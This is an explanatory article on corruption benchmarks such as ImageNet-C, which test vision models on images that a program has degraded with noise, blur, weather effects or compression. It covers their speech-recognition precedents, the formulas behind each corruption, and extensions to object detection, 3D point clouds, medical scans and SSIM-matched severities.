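# Corruption Benchmarks: Testing Vision Models on Artificially Degraded Images and Video

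## What a corruption benchmark measures

A corruption benchmark tests how well a computer-vision model handles degraded images. Its makers use a program to add noise, blur, fog or some other defect to the images in a labelled dataset, then compare the model's accuracy on the degraded images with its accuracy on the originals. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known example, ImageNet-C, which is made from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 object categories.

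Such a test is needed because ImageNet contains few blurred or noisy pictures. Its images come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where users upload the shots they like, often the best of several attempts. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, point out that models are both trained and tested on these pictures. A published accuracy figure therefore shows, at best, how well a model will do on more pictures of the same quality. Nobody selects the best shots from a camera on a car or a robot, so its images will include fog, sensor noise and motion blur.

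One way to test how a model handles fog is to photograph thousands of objects in fog and pay people to label them. The same work would have to be repeated for snow, low light and camera shake, at several strengths each. The results would also be hard to interpret, because the foggy photographs would show different streets and objects from the clear ones, and a fall in accuracy might come from those differences as much as from the fog.

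### Why corrupt a labelled test set

A corruption benchmark degrades the images in an existing test set and reuses their labels, since a blurred picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, at five strengths each, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which yields 3.75 million labelled test images. Each clean image also serves as a control. The object, framing and lighting are the same in both versions, so a change in the model's answer is due to the corruption.

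The experimenter can also increase the strength of a corruption in steps and measure how accuracy falls. Vasiljevic and colleagues did this with VGG-16, a widely used image classifier at the time, by simulating defocus blur, which spreads each point of the image over a small disc. This gives a cleaner curve than any collection of naturally blurred photographs would. They counted an answer as correct if the true category was among the model's top five guesses. Accuracy was 90.88% on sharp images, 88.06% with a disc of radius 2 pixels, 81.48% with radius 4, and 60.97% with radius 8.

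A *corruption* is a programmed change that lowers the quality of an image or video and is meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. *Clean data* are the uncorrupted originals. *Severity* is the strength setting of a corruption, from 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest) in ImageNet-C. A *distribution shift* is any systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on, such as fog or a new city. A *natural shift* is a distribution shift present in the data as captured, without editing. Corruption benchmarks create a distribution shift on purpose, with a known cause and an adjustable size.

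Corruption benchmarks depend on *label preservation*, the assumption that the original label is still correct after corruption and that the image still holds enough information to recover it. The label's correctness is rarely in doubt, since blurring a photo of a dog does not change which animal it shows. Evidence is needed that the label can still be recovered, because failure on an unreadable image is not evidence of a weakness in the model.

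Vasiljevic and colleagues briefly trained VGG-16 further on a mix of sharp and blurred images, and its accuracy at blur radius 8 rose from 60.97% to 87.01%. This shows that the blurred images still contained most of the necessary information. Human recognition is another way to check whether degraded images keep that information. Dodge and Karam (2016) found in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* that under heavy pixel noise the average accuracy of four classifiers dropped below 20%, although people could still recognise the images easily.

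The assumption fails at the highest severities. Dodge and Karam lowered contrast by blending each photograph with a grey image in steps, and at the last step only grey remains. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severities as running from "negligible to pulverizing". Errors on pulverised images count the same as any others towards accuracy, so the lowest scores in a corruption benchmark can partly reflect images that nobody could identify.

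### The formal definition, and the adversarial alternative

Hendrycks and Dietterich put the idea into a formula. Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label and $D$ the distribution from which clean labelled images come. Ordinary accuracy is the probability that the classifier gets such an image right, $P_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(x)=y)$. Now add a set $C$ of corruption functions, each of which turns a clean image $x$ into a corrupted image $c(x)$. Corruption robustness is

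$$E_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

The inner part is the classifier's accuracy under one corruption, and the outer expectation $E$ averages that accuracy over the corruptions in $C$.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition weights each corruption by a probability, $P_C(c)$, that approximates its frequency in the real world. That frequency is hard to estimate, and neither their benchmark, ImageNet-C, nor the benchmarks that follow its pattern include an estimate. ImageNet-C gives its 15 corruption types equal weight in the final average and adds up the errors at the five severities without weighting them. Hendrycks and Dietterich consider these types common, but nobody counted how often frost affects camera images compared with defocus.

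The weight given to each corruption can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A classifies 80% of foggy images and 40% of noisy ones correctly, while model B gets 62% of each right. With equal weights, B scores higher, 62% to 60%. For a camera that meets fog nine times as often as noise, A scores higher, 76% to 62%. Equal weighting is a reasonable convention when nobody knows where a model will be used, but the resulting score is not an estimate of accuracy in any particular place.

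The definition also differs from what most work on robustness in deep learning was measuring at the time. An *adversarial example* is an image with a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that somebody has computed specifically to make a classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the corresponding notion of robustness as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

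Here $\delta$ is the change to the pixel values and $b$ is a small budget that limits its size. The formula has a minimum where the other has an average: it asks for accuracy under the most damaging change within the budget. (Read literally, it applies one $\delta$ to every image. Adversarial testing more commonly lets the attacker compute a new one for each.)

An adversarial test requires a new search for damaging changes for each model, whereas a corruption benchmark is a fixed set of files that anyone can download and use. Corruptions can be large and obvious, while adversarial changes have to stay small. However, a good average score on a corruption benchmark does not guarantee good worst-case performance. A model that gets 80% right on 14 corruption types and 0% on the fifteenth still averages about 75%.

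Dodge and Karam defend the focus on ordinary defects by saying that carefully chosen adversarial noise is unlikely in practice, while defects from taking, sending and storing images are common. That is a good argument as long as nobody has a reason to attack the system. Robustness to adversarial noise and robustness to ordinary defects also do not always occur together. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence against adversarial examples that other researchers had already broken. Its predictions still flipped 41% less often under mild everyday changes such as slight blur or a small shift in brightness.

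### Noisy speech, then blurred photographs

Speech researchers used this kind of test long before vision researchers did. Steeneken (1993) describes NOISEX-92, a controlled experiment in which software had to recognise spoken digits in artificially noisy recordings. The best-known successor, Aurora 2, grew out of an effort to set a standard for speech recognition over mobile phones. *Evaluation of the SPLICE Algorithm on the Aurora2 Database* (Droppo, Deng and Acero, 2001) describes how Aurora 2 digitally adds recorded noise from places such as subways, restaurants and airports to an existing set of spoken digits.

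Hirsch (2001), in *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends*, describes how to build a related test from spoken Wall Street Journal sentences. The program cuts a random stretch of noise as long as the utterance, measures the energy of both, scales the noise to reach the desired energy ratio, and adds it to the utterance. Hirsch turned 330 utterances, each recorded with two microphones, into 14 test sets, with one clean set and six noisy sets for each microphone.

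In speech tests, the ratio of speech energy to noise energy corresponds to severity in image tests. Engineers state it in decibels: at 20 dB the speech has a hundred times the energy of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −5 dB the noise has about three times the energy of the speech. Droppo and colleagues ran recordings through their own noise-removal method before passing them to a recogniser trained on clean speech. Word accuracy was 99.02% on clean recordings, 91.56% at 10 dB, 53.44% at 0 dB and 20.48% at −5 dB. The noise-removal method was trained on four of the noise types. Averaged over the noise levels from 20 to 0 dB, accuracy was 86.98% on those four types and 80.92% on four unfamiliar ones. The makers of Aurora had anticipated this problem. According to ISLRN's *AURORA Project Database 2.0* (2014), a catalogue entry for the database, the second release added a test set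 whose noises did not match those used in training.

Speech researchers also argued early about realism. In *The CHiME corpus* (2010), Christensen, Barker and colleagues objected that Aurora mixed the same noise into speech at every level, which produced sounds nobody hears in real life, such as a busy cafeteria a hundred times weaker than the speaker's voice. They instead recorded many hours of background sound in a family home and, for each speech-to-noise ratio they wanted, looked for a stretch that produced it at its natural loudness. They admitted that speech recorded in a quiet booth still didn't capture how people in a noisy room raise their voices or wait for a quiet moment.

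Early image tests were small. n-MNIST, for example, applied noise, motion blur and reduced contrast to a standard set of handwritten digits. Dodge and Karam then tested ordinary photographs in what they describe as the first large-scale evaluation of its kind. They took 10,000 ImageNet validation images, ten from each category, and applied blur, noise, reduced contrast and two kinds of compression at several strengths. All four classifiers they tested were sensitive to blur and noise. Compression did little harm until image quality became very low.

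Much of the work over the next two years tested whether training on a defect would cure the weakness. Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017), in *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied retraining on motion blur, defocus blur, noise and combinations of them. Vasiljevic and colleagues found that training on one kind of blur helped with some other kinds but not all. Extra training on camera shake raised accuracy on strongly defocused images from 60.97% to 82.36%, and it also helped with straight-line motion blur. Extra training on defocus slightly lowered accuracy on motion blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich later summarised this work as showing that training on one type of blur is not enough to generalise to others, which is too negative a summary because training on camera shake did help with other types.

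*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) reported that extra training on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, did not help with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, then trained a network from scratch on salt-and-pepper noise and tested it on uniform noise. The network performed at chance, with one correct answer in sixteen, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to a person.

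Geirhos and colleagues made the most careful comparison of humans and networks in this period. Observers in a laboratory saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, over 82,880 trials and twelve kinds of degradation. The observers matched the networks on simple colour changes and beat them on everything else, by a wide margin for noise and blur. People do not grow up seeing most of these distortions, so the observers' advantage did not come simply from practice. The researchers conclude that it is possible in principle to generalise well to unfamiliar defects.

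Before ImageNet-C, every group chose its own distortions, distortion strengths and subset of images, so their results could not be compared. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018) introduced ImageNet-C, which fixed all three in advance, partly to stop researchers from picking the distortions that favored their method.

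### Three sources of degraded images

The easiest corruptions to produce are *2D corruptions*, which a program computes from pixel values alone. ImageNet-C's fog, for example, is a generated cloud pattern laid over the photograph without regard to distance, so a distant hill gets no more fog than a nearby fence. The early benchmarks relied on 2D corruptions because they can be applied to any labelled image.

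A *physically grounded corruption* starts from a model of the scene, the optics or the sensor. Fog of this kind thickens with distance, so simulating it requires a known or estimated distance for each part of the image. Realistic defocus also requires distances, because a real lens blurs objects more the farther they are from the plane of focus. Vasiljevic and colleagues note this, but they applied the same blur to the whole image to keep the analysis simple. Physically grounded corruptions should look more like the real effects, but they require more information about each image, and errors in that information carry over into the corrupted image.

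The remaining option is to use images captured under real adverse conditions. These include effects that the corruption programs leave out, such as changes in behaviour. Drivers in real fog switch on their lights and slow down, much as speakers raise their voices in noise. Speech researchers had both kinds of data by 2002, when *Evaluation of SPLICE* (Droppo and Deng, 2002) tested the same method on the synthetic noise of Aurora 2 and the realistic noise of Aurora 3. Captured images need new labels, usually have no matching clean versions, and don't let researchers set the severity of the fog. However, only captured images can show whether a score on synthetic fog predicts performance in real fog.

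## How ImageNet-C degrades an image

To make one ImageNet-C picture, a program takes a photograph from ImageNet's validation set, resizes it and crops it to 224 by 224 pixels, the standard input size for classifiers at the time. Most of the corruption functions then divide the stored colour values, which run from 0 to 255, by 255, so that 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. They change these values and clip the results, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. The program converts the values back and saves the picture as a lightly compressed JPEG. With 15 functions and five severities, it makes 75 versions of every photograph.

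All 15 types are 2D corruptions, meaning that each function receives only pixel values and a severity number. Hendrycks and Dietterich add random variation where they can, for example by generating a new cloud pattern for each foggy image.

The table lists the main settings for ImageNet-sized pictures. These settings come from yamle, a Python library that contains an adapted copy of Hendrycks and Dietterich's public code. This copy supports other image sizes and replaces the original motion blur function.

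| Family | Corruption | Setting | Severity 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | standard deviation σ | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 |
| | Shot | photons at full brightness, *c* | 60, 25, 12, 5, 3 |
| | Impulse | share of values replaced | 3%, 6%, 9%, 17%, 27% |
| Blur | Defocus | disc radius in pixels | 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| | Frosted glass | largest pixel shift | 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 |
| | Motion | radius / σ in pixels | 10/3, 15/5, 15/8, 15/12, 20/15 |
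| | Zoom | largest enlargement, approximate | 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% |
| Weather | Snow | weight of the original colours | 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.65, 0.55 |
| | Frost | weights of photograph and frost | photograph: 1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.65, 0.6; frost: 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.75 |
| | Fog | amount *a* and smoothness | amount: 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3; smoothness: 2, 2, 1.7, 1.5, 1.4 |
| | Brightness | amount added | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 |
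| Digital | Contrast | remaining contrast | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |
| | Elastic | largest overall shift, share of image side | 10%, 20%, 2%, 2%, 2% |
| | Pixelate | remaining side length | 60%, 50%, 40%, 30%, 25% |
| | JPEG | quality setting | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 |

### Noise

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each colour value of each pixel. If $x$ is the original value and $y$ the corrupted one,

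$$y=\mathrm{clip}(x+n),\qquad n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

A colour value of 0.4 is 102 on the 0–255 scale. At severity 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, or about 20 levels. A random draw one standard deviation above average raises the value to 0.48, or 122, and a draw 1.5 standard deviations below average lowers it to 0.28, or 71. At severity 5, the standard deviation is 0.38, or about 97 levels. The same two draws now give 0.78, or 199, and −0.17, which is clipped to 0. At this severity, about 15% of draws reduce the original value to 0, and another 6% raise it to 255.

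Shot noise imitates the randomness of light itself. Light arrives as separate photons, so the number that reach a pixel during an exposure varies by chance. The function converts the pixel value into an expected number of photons, draws a random count $k$ from a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent events), and converts that count back:

$$y=\mathrm{clip}(k/c),\qquad k\sim\mathrm{Poisson}(cx)$$

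Here $c$ is the average number of photons at full brightness. At severity 1, $c$ is 60, so the value 0.4 corresponds to 24 photons on average, give or take about five. A count of 29 gives 29/60, or 123 on the 0–255 scale. At severity 5, $c$ is 3 and the average count is only 1.2. Photons come in whole numbers, so the corrupted value can only be 0, 85, 170 or 255, with probabilities of about 30%, 36%, 22% and 12%.

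At this brightness, the two kinds of noise are almost equally strong at every severity. They differ at other brightnesses because the standard deviation of shot noise is $\sqrt{x/c}$, so shot noise is weaker in dark areas and a completely black pixel gets none. Gaussian noise has the same strength everywhere, apart from the effect of clipping.

Impulse noise sets randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 1, as errors in transmitted data can do. It selects values separately in each of the three colour channels, which produces brightly coloured specks. At severity 5 it replaces 27% of the values, so about 61% of the pixels have at least one replaced value.

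The range of Gaussian noise is close to that in earlier work by Dodge and Karam, who used standard deviations from 10 to 100 levels to model low-quality camera sensors. The weakness of this model is that it adds noise to a finished picture, whereas in a camera noise enters at the sensor. Each sensor pixel usually records only one colour, and the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, which spreads the noise into small blotches. The camera then brightens the shadows and often removes some of the noise. The noise in ImageNet-C does not go through these steps and changes every value independently.

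The shot noise formula also assumes that a pixel's stored value is proportional to the amount of light. Standard image files use a curve that gives more of the scale to dark tones, so a stored value of 0.4 represents about 13% of the light at full brightness, but the formula gives that pixel 40% of the photon count at full brightness.

### Blur

Defocus blur replaces each pixel with the average of the pixels in a disc around it:

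$$y(p)=\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{q\in D_r}x(p+q)$$

$D_r$ is the set of pixel offsets within a distance $r$ of the centre. Each new pixel is the average of 29 old ones when the radius is 3, and of 317 when it is 10. The code also softens the edge of the disc slightly. Severity 4 has a radius of 8 pixels, one of the strengths that Vasiljevic and colleagues tested.

Motion blur averages along a line instead of over a disc. Pixels near the middle of the line count most:

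$$y(p)=\frac{\sum_{k=-R}^{R}w_k\,x(p+k\,u_\theta)}{\sum_{k=-R}^{R}w_k},\qquad w_k=e^{-k^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

$R$ is the radius, σ controls how quickly the weights fall off, and $u_\theta$ is a one-pixel step in a randomly chosen direction. The PHP manual page *Imagick::motionBlurImage*, which covers motion blur in the ImageMagick image editor, describes the same three controls and recommends a radius larger than σ. At severity 1 the weights fade almost to zero at the ends of the line. At severity 5 the end pixels still have about 41% of the central weight, so the result is closer to an even streak, 41 pixels long and almost a fifth of the width of the picture.

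Zoom blur averages the photograph with a series of slightly enlarged copies, which leaves the centre fairly sharp and smears the edges outwards. Frosted glass blur applies a slight blur, randomly swaps nearby pixels, and then blurs the picture again.

All of these functions ignore how far objects are from the camera. ImageNet-C's defocus blurs a dog and the trees behind it equally. The functions also miss how distance changes the effect of camera movement. When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects smear more than distant ones, and when it moves forwards, nearby objects grow faster. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that zoom blur occurs when a camera moves rapidly towards an object, but ImageNet-C enlarges everything at the same rate, as turning a zoom lens does.

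The functions also average stored pixel values, whereas real blur mixes light before the camera encodes it. If a blurred edge mixes equal amounts of black and white, the program stores 128, but mixing the light itself would give about 188 with the standard encoding curve. Small bright lights therefore fade faster in simulated blur than in a real photograph.

### Weather

Fog combines the photograph with a random cloud pattern $F$, whose values run from 0 to 1:

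$$y=(x+aF)\,\frac{m}{m+a}$$

The number $a$ sets the amount of cloud, and $m$ is the brightest value in the photograph, usually close to 1. The final fraction scales the sum back into the valid range, which also reduces the contrast of the original scene to about 40% at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5. Severities 3 and 4 have the same amount of cloud and differ only in how rough it is.

The cloud pattern comes from the *diamond-square algorithm*, a method for generating natural-looking random terrain. The algorithm starts with a coarse grid of values and gives the centre of each square the average of its four corners plus a random offset. It then fills in the midpoint of each edge in the same way, from the four nearest values. Each round halves the grid spacing and shrinks the random offsets, until every pixel has a value. Shrinking the offsets faster makes the clouds smoother, with less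 fine detail.

Because nothing in this procedure depends on distance, the thickest patch can land on the nearest object and the clearest patch on the horizon.

The frost function cuts a random piece out of a photograph of frost and adds it to the picture, using the two weights given in the table. The code lists six frost photographs but picks one with a random number that can only take five values, so the frost in all 250,000 frosted images comes from the first five photographs. The ice crystals in these photographs are sharp, whereas frost on the front of a lens would normally be far out of focus and would blur the scene behind it.

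To make snow, the program generates random dots, enlarges them, removes the faint ones and smears the rest into streaks. It then makes the scene paler and greyer and adds the streaks twice, the second time upside down. None of the snow settles on roofs or roads. Near and distant objects also have the same amount of snow in front of them, although a real scene would have far more flakes between the camera and a distant house than between the camera and a nearby dog.

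Hendrycks and Dietterich put brightness in the weather family because it varies with daylight. Their function adds a constant to the brightness of every pixel, so at severity 5 pure black becomes mid-grey. More daylight or a longer exposure would multiply the light instead, leaving black unchanged. The function never darkens a picture, so ImageNet-C represents low light only through noise and reduced contrast.

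### Digital corruptions

JPEG compression is the most realistic corruption in the set, since the program simply saves the picture with a real JPEG encoder. The encoder divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength $S$ of each pattern to a multiple of a step size $Q$:

$$\hat{S}=Q\cdot\mathrm{round}(S/Q)$$

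Larger steps save space but erase fine patterns and make the block edges visible. In the common libjpeg encoder, a quality setting $q$ below 50 multiplies the standard step sizes by $50/q$, so the steps are twice the standard size at severity 1 and about seven times at severity 5.

Milder settings would hardly have tested anything, though these look extreme compared with the quality of ordinary photographs. Dodge and Karam found in initial experiments that their networks' accuracy did not fall significantly between quality 100 and quality 20. Severity 1 has a quality of 25, which is within that range.

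Pixelation shrinks the picture and enlarges it again, leaving a grid of only 56 by 56 squares at severity 5. The contrast function moves every value towards the average colour of the picture, $y=(x-\mu)c+\mu$, where $\mu$ is that average and $c$ is the fraction of contrast that remains. At severity 5, the full range from black to white shrinks to about 13 of the original 255 levels. The function changes only contrast, whereas photographs usually lose contrast through physical causes that have other effects too, such as haze, which fades distant objects more, or weak light, which adds noise.

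Hendrycks and Dietterich name a real-world setting or cause for nearly every corruption type, but they describe elastic transformation only as stretching or contracting small regions. At severities 1 and 2, the function mainly tilts, stretches and shifts the whole image. From severity 3 onwards, these movements are much smaller, and fine ripples cause most of the damage. A change in accuracy between severities 2 and 3 may therefore be due entirely to the different kind of distortion rather than to its strength.

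### File storage and image size

Saving the corrupted pictures as JPEGs adds a second corruption to all of them. Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge that a picture with Gaussian noise, for example, also has slight compression damage. Compression changes the noise pattern because noise consists largely of the fine detail that JPEG encoders round off.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compared the released JPEG files with the same corruptions computed in memory, where each corrupted picture goes straight to the model without being saved. It reports that the released files are significantly harder, apparently because of compression artefacts that a person would barely notice. A model can therefore appear to improve on ImageNet-C merely because its developers skipped the saving step.

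For this reason, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats the two versions as separate tests. Its 38 corruption types include in-memory and on-disk versions of Gaussian noise and almost every other ImageNet-C corruption. In the dataset's instructions, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, Hendrycks strongly prefers the released JPEGs because everyone then tests on identical images. That is the right choice for comparing models, but it makes the name "Gaussian noise" slightly inaccurate, since JPEG compression also alters the images.

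Recomputing the corruptions carries another risk, because small differences between programs change the test. TensorFlow's collection of ready-made datasets includes its own version of ImageNet-C, and the notes for version 3.1.0 list fixes to the order of cropping and resizing and to the file encoding. In yamle's replacement for motion blur, a comment describes a horizontal streak, but the code fills a column of the grid, which makes the streak vertical before the random rotation.

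Image size matters because many settings are in pixels. A disc with a radius of 10 is 21 pixels across, which is 9% of the width of an ImageNet-C picture but would be two thirds of the width of a picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories at 64 by 64 pixels, and yamle's copy of the code has weaker settings for both sizes. For CIFAR-10, the strongest Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, which is lower than at severity 2 on ImageNet, and JPEG quality ranges from 80 at the mildest setting to 40 at the harshest.

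The datasets are also stored differently. *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) provides its small images as arrays of numbers, which add no compression damage. Severity-5 results on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C therefore have little in common except the severity level.

The effect of a corruption can depend on image size even when the corruption is defined as a proportion. *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021), which examines how models learn from degraded pictures, resizes all the pictures to a common size before degrading them. Otherwise, shrinking every picture by the same factor would harm the larger ones less.

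ImageNet-C's noise is stronger than it looks because the program adds it after shrinking the photograph, whereas a real camera's noise is there beforehand. Shrinking a large photograph tenfold in each direction by averaging combines a hundred old pixels into each new one, which makes noise that is independent from pixel to pixel ten times weaker. To end up with severity-1 noise of 20 levels, the original would need noise with a standard deviation of about 200 levels, which is impossible for values between 0 and 255. Noise this strong can survive only if the original picture was small or tightly cropped, or if the noise formed blotches many pixels wide.

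### Four corruptions for tuning

Researchers who develop a more robust model need something to test it on along the way. If they used the 15 benchmark corruptions for this, they would gradually fit the model to them and overestimate its robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore supply four additional corruptions, one for each family:

- *Speckle noise* multiplies each value by a random factor, so bright areas get more noise than dark ones.
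- *Gaussian blur* averages each pixel with its neighbours and gives less weight to those farther away.
- *Spatter* imitates drops on the lens. It shows water at severities 1 to 3 and mud at 4 and 5.
- *Saturate* changes how colourful the picture is. The first two severities remove most of the colour, and the other three exaggerate it.

Two of the four closely resemble corruptions in the main set. Speckle noise, like shot noise, grows with brightness, and Gaussian blur differs from defocus blur mainly in how it weights nearby pixels when averaging them. Tuning a method on these two therefore partly tunes it for the test corruptions as well.

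Later work sometimes combines the groups. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer the internal representations of image models, pools all 19 corruptions. It excludes severity 5 because that level changes the pictures too drastically. In its tests of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, Gaussian noise visibly reduced accuracy from severity 3 and shot noise from severity 4.

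### From photographs to street scenes, 3D shapes and medical scans

The method needs only a labelled test set and a list of corruption functions, so other researchers soon applied it elsewhere. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis et al., 2019) extended it to object detection, where a model must find each object and draw a box around it. The paper's benchmarks include COCO-C, made from a large collection of everyday scenes, and Cityscapes-C, made from street scenes photographed from a car. Michaelis and colleagues also released software that can corrupt any image.

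Preserving labels is harder in object detection because the label includes each object's position. Noise and fog don't move objects, but the elastic transformation in ImageNet-C can shift parts of the picture by up to a fifth of its width. A shift that large doesn't affect the label "dog", but it would leave a bounding box in the wrong place. Detection therefore needs gentler settings for this corruption.

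The flaws of 2D corruptions are also more serious in street scenes. A Cityscapes picture is 2,048 pixels wide, so a blur disc 21 pixels across covers only 1% of its width. The picture may show both a parked car a few metres away and a junction at the end of the street, so uniform fog is a poor approximation. It is tolerable for a close-up of a dog, where most of what matters is at one distance.

A *point cloud* is a set of points in space that outlines the surface of an object, such as the output of a laser scanner. Corruptions must move, add or remove points, because a point cloud has no colours to blur or brighten. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed 15 such corruptions for ModelNet40, a set of 12,308 shapes in 40 categories taken from computer-aided design models. They called the result ModelNet40-C.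 Five corruptions change the density of points, for example by deleting clusters. Five more add noise by shifting existing points or scattering new ones. The other five rotate, shear or bend the whole shape.

Sun and colleagues had to take more care to preserve labels than was needed for ImageNet-C, because moving a shape's points can change what object it represents. They limited rotations to 15 degrees and checked that the corrupted shapes were still recognisable. They left out changes of position and size, which a model's preprocessing can easily undo.

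Two of the corruptions in ModelNet40-C simulate what a scanner misses when one part of an object hides another. Because the researchers had the complete 3D models, they could trace rays from the scanner to the surface to find which points it would reach. These physically grounded corruptions have no obvious scale from weak to strong, so the researchers used five viewing angles in place of the five severities. Across all of ModelNet40-C, the tested models made about three times as many errors as on the clean shapes.

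Medical imaging required a different list of corruptions for almost every kind of scan. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) covers 12 datasets and nine imaging methods. It omits snow, frost and fog, and only JPEG compression and pixelation apply to all 12 datasets. Microscope images of tissue and blood get stain deposits and air bubbles. Skin photographs get text from the camera's display and the black corners left by a dermatoscope, a magnifier for examining skin. X-ray images get several types of noise and changes in the curve that controls brightness. Breast ultrasound images get the speckle noise that tissue causes by scattering sound waves.

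ImageNet-C only brightens images, while MedMNIST-C has separate corruptions for brighter and darker images in most of the datasets where it varies brightness. It only darkens retina photographs. Because some diseases are much rarer than others in the data, Di Salvo and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which gives every category the same weight regardless of how many images it has.

On ImageNet-C, the classifier ResNet-50 is more robust than the older VGG networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested, but on the medical images it was less robust than VGG-16. ResNet-50's average balanced accuracy fell from 75.4% to 56.2%, while VGG-16's fell from 80.5% to 65.9%. A vision transformer, a more recent type of network, fell from 78.9% to 72.0%. Di Salvo and colleagues suspect that the amount of training data plays a part; it ranges from 546 images in the smallest dataset to 165,466 in the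 largest. A hospital could not have used ImageNet-C scores to choose the more robust of the two older networks.

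## Setting the strength and computing the score

A model's score on a corruption benchmark depends partly on how strong the benchmark's designers make each corruption and how they combine the resulting errors into one number. Hendrycks and Dietterich give no rule for the five severities in ImageNet-C and seem to have set them by eye. As a result, the same severity level is not equally hard across corruptions. AlexNet, the 2012 network they use as a reference, misclassifies 43.5% of clean ImageNet pictures. Averaged over the five severities, its error rises by 13 percentage points under brightness, to 56.5%, and by 49 points under impulse noise, to 92.3%.

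The same setting can also affect two pictures differently. For example, brightening makes objects harder to see in a bright picture but easier to see in a dark one (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*).

### Matching strengths with SSIM

Later benchmarks set the strength of a corruption by measuring how much it changes the picture. The usual measure is *SSIM*, or structural similarity, which compares the clean and corrupted pictures one small window at a time. For a clean window $x$ and its corrupted version $y$,

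$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average pixel value in a window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the two windows, which is high when their light and dark pixels line up. The first fraction compares brightness and the second compares the pattern of light and dark. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The SSIM of the whole picture is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

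Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, used SSIM to align their benchmark with ImageNet-C. Most of their corruptions follow the scene's geometry. Where a corruption had a counterpart in ImageNet-C, such as motion blur, they adjusted its strength until both versions had the same average SSIM at each severity. They kept the other corruptions within a similar SSIM range. This makes it fairer to compare a 2D corruption with its 3D version, but also copies ImageNet-C's uneven severities into the new benchmark.

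Two pictures with the same average SSIM can be damaged by different amounts in each part. Suppose a uniform blur gives every window an SSIM of 0.7, while a depth-based blur leaves half the picture sharp, with an SSIM of 1. The other half must then fall to 0.4 to reach the same average. The picture with depth-based blur is easier than the uniformly blurred one if the object is in the sharp half and harder if it is in the blurred half.

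*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) used SSIM to compare different types of corruption. The benchmark applies 20 corruptions to video from a pair of cameras. Each corruption has only one strength, because testing a single model on all 20 can produce 2.1 terabytes of raw data. Most corruptions were tuned to an SSIM of about 0.7, but noise was tuned to about 0.2 because SSIM is more sensitive to noise than to blur.

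This difference follows from the formula. Suppose a window of almost uniform sky has a standard deviation of 2 levels on the 0–255 scale, and we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 levels, about the amount in ImageNet-C's mildest Gaussian noise. The covariance stays at 4, while the variance of the corrupted window rises to 404. With the usual value of 58.5 for $C_2$, the second fraction is 66.5/466.5, or 0.14. In a strongly textured window with a standard deviation of 40 levels, the fraction is 0.89 with the same noise. Blur hardly changes the sky because there is almost no detail to remove. Noise therefore gives a picture with large smooth areas a very low SSIM, even when a person can still easily make out the picture.

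The resulting corruption strengths in RobustSpring do not match any single ImageNet-C severity level. Its Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.115 on the 0–1 scale, slightly weaker than ImageNet-C's severity 2, while its JPEG quality setting of 6 is harsher than severity 5.

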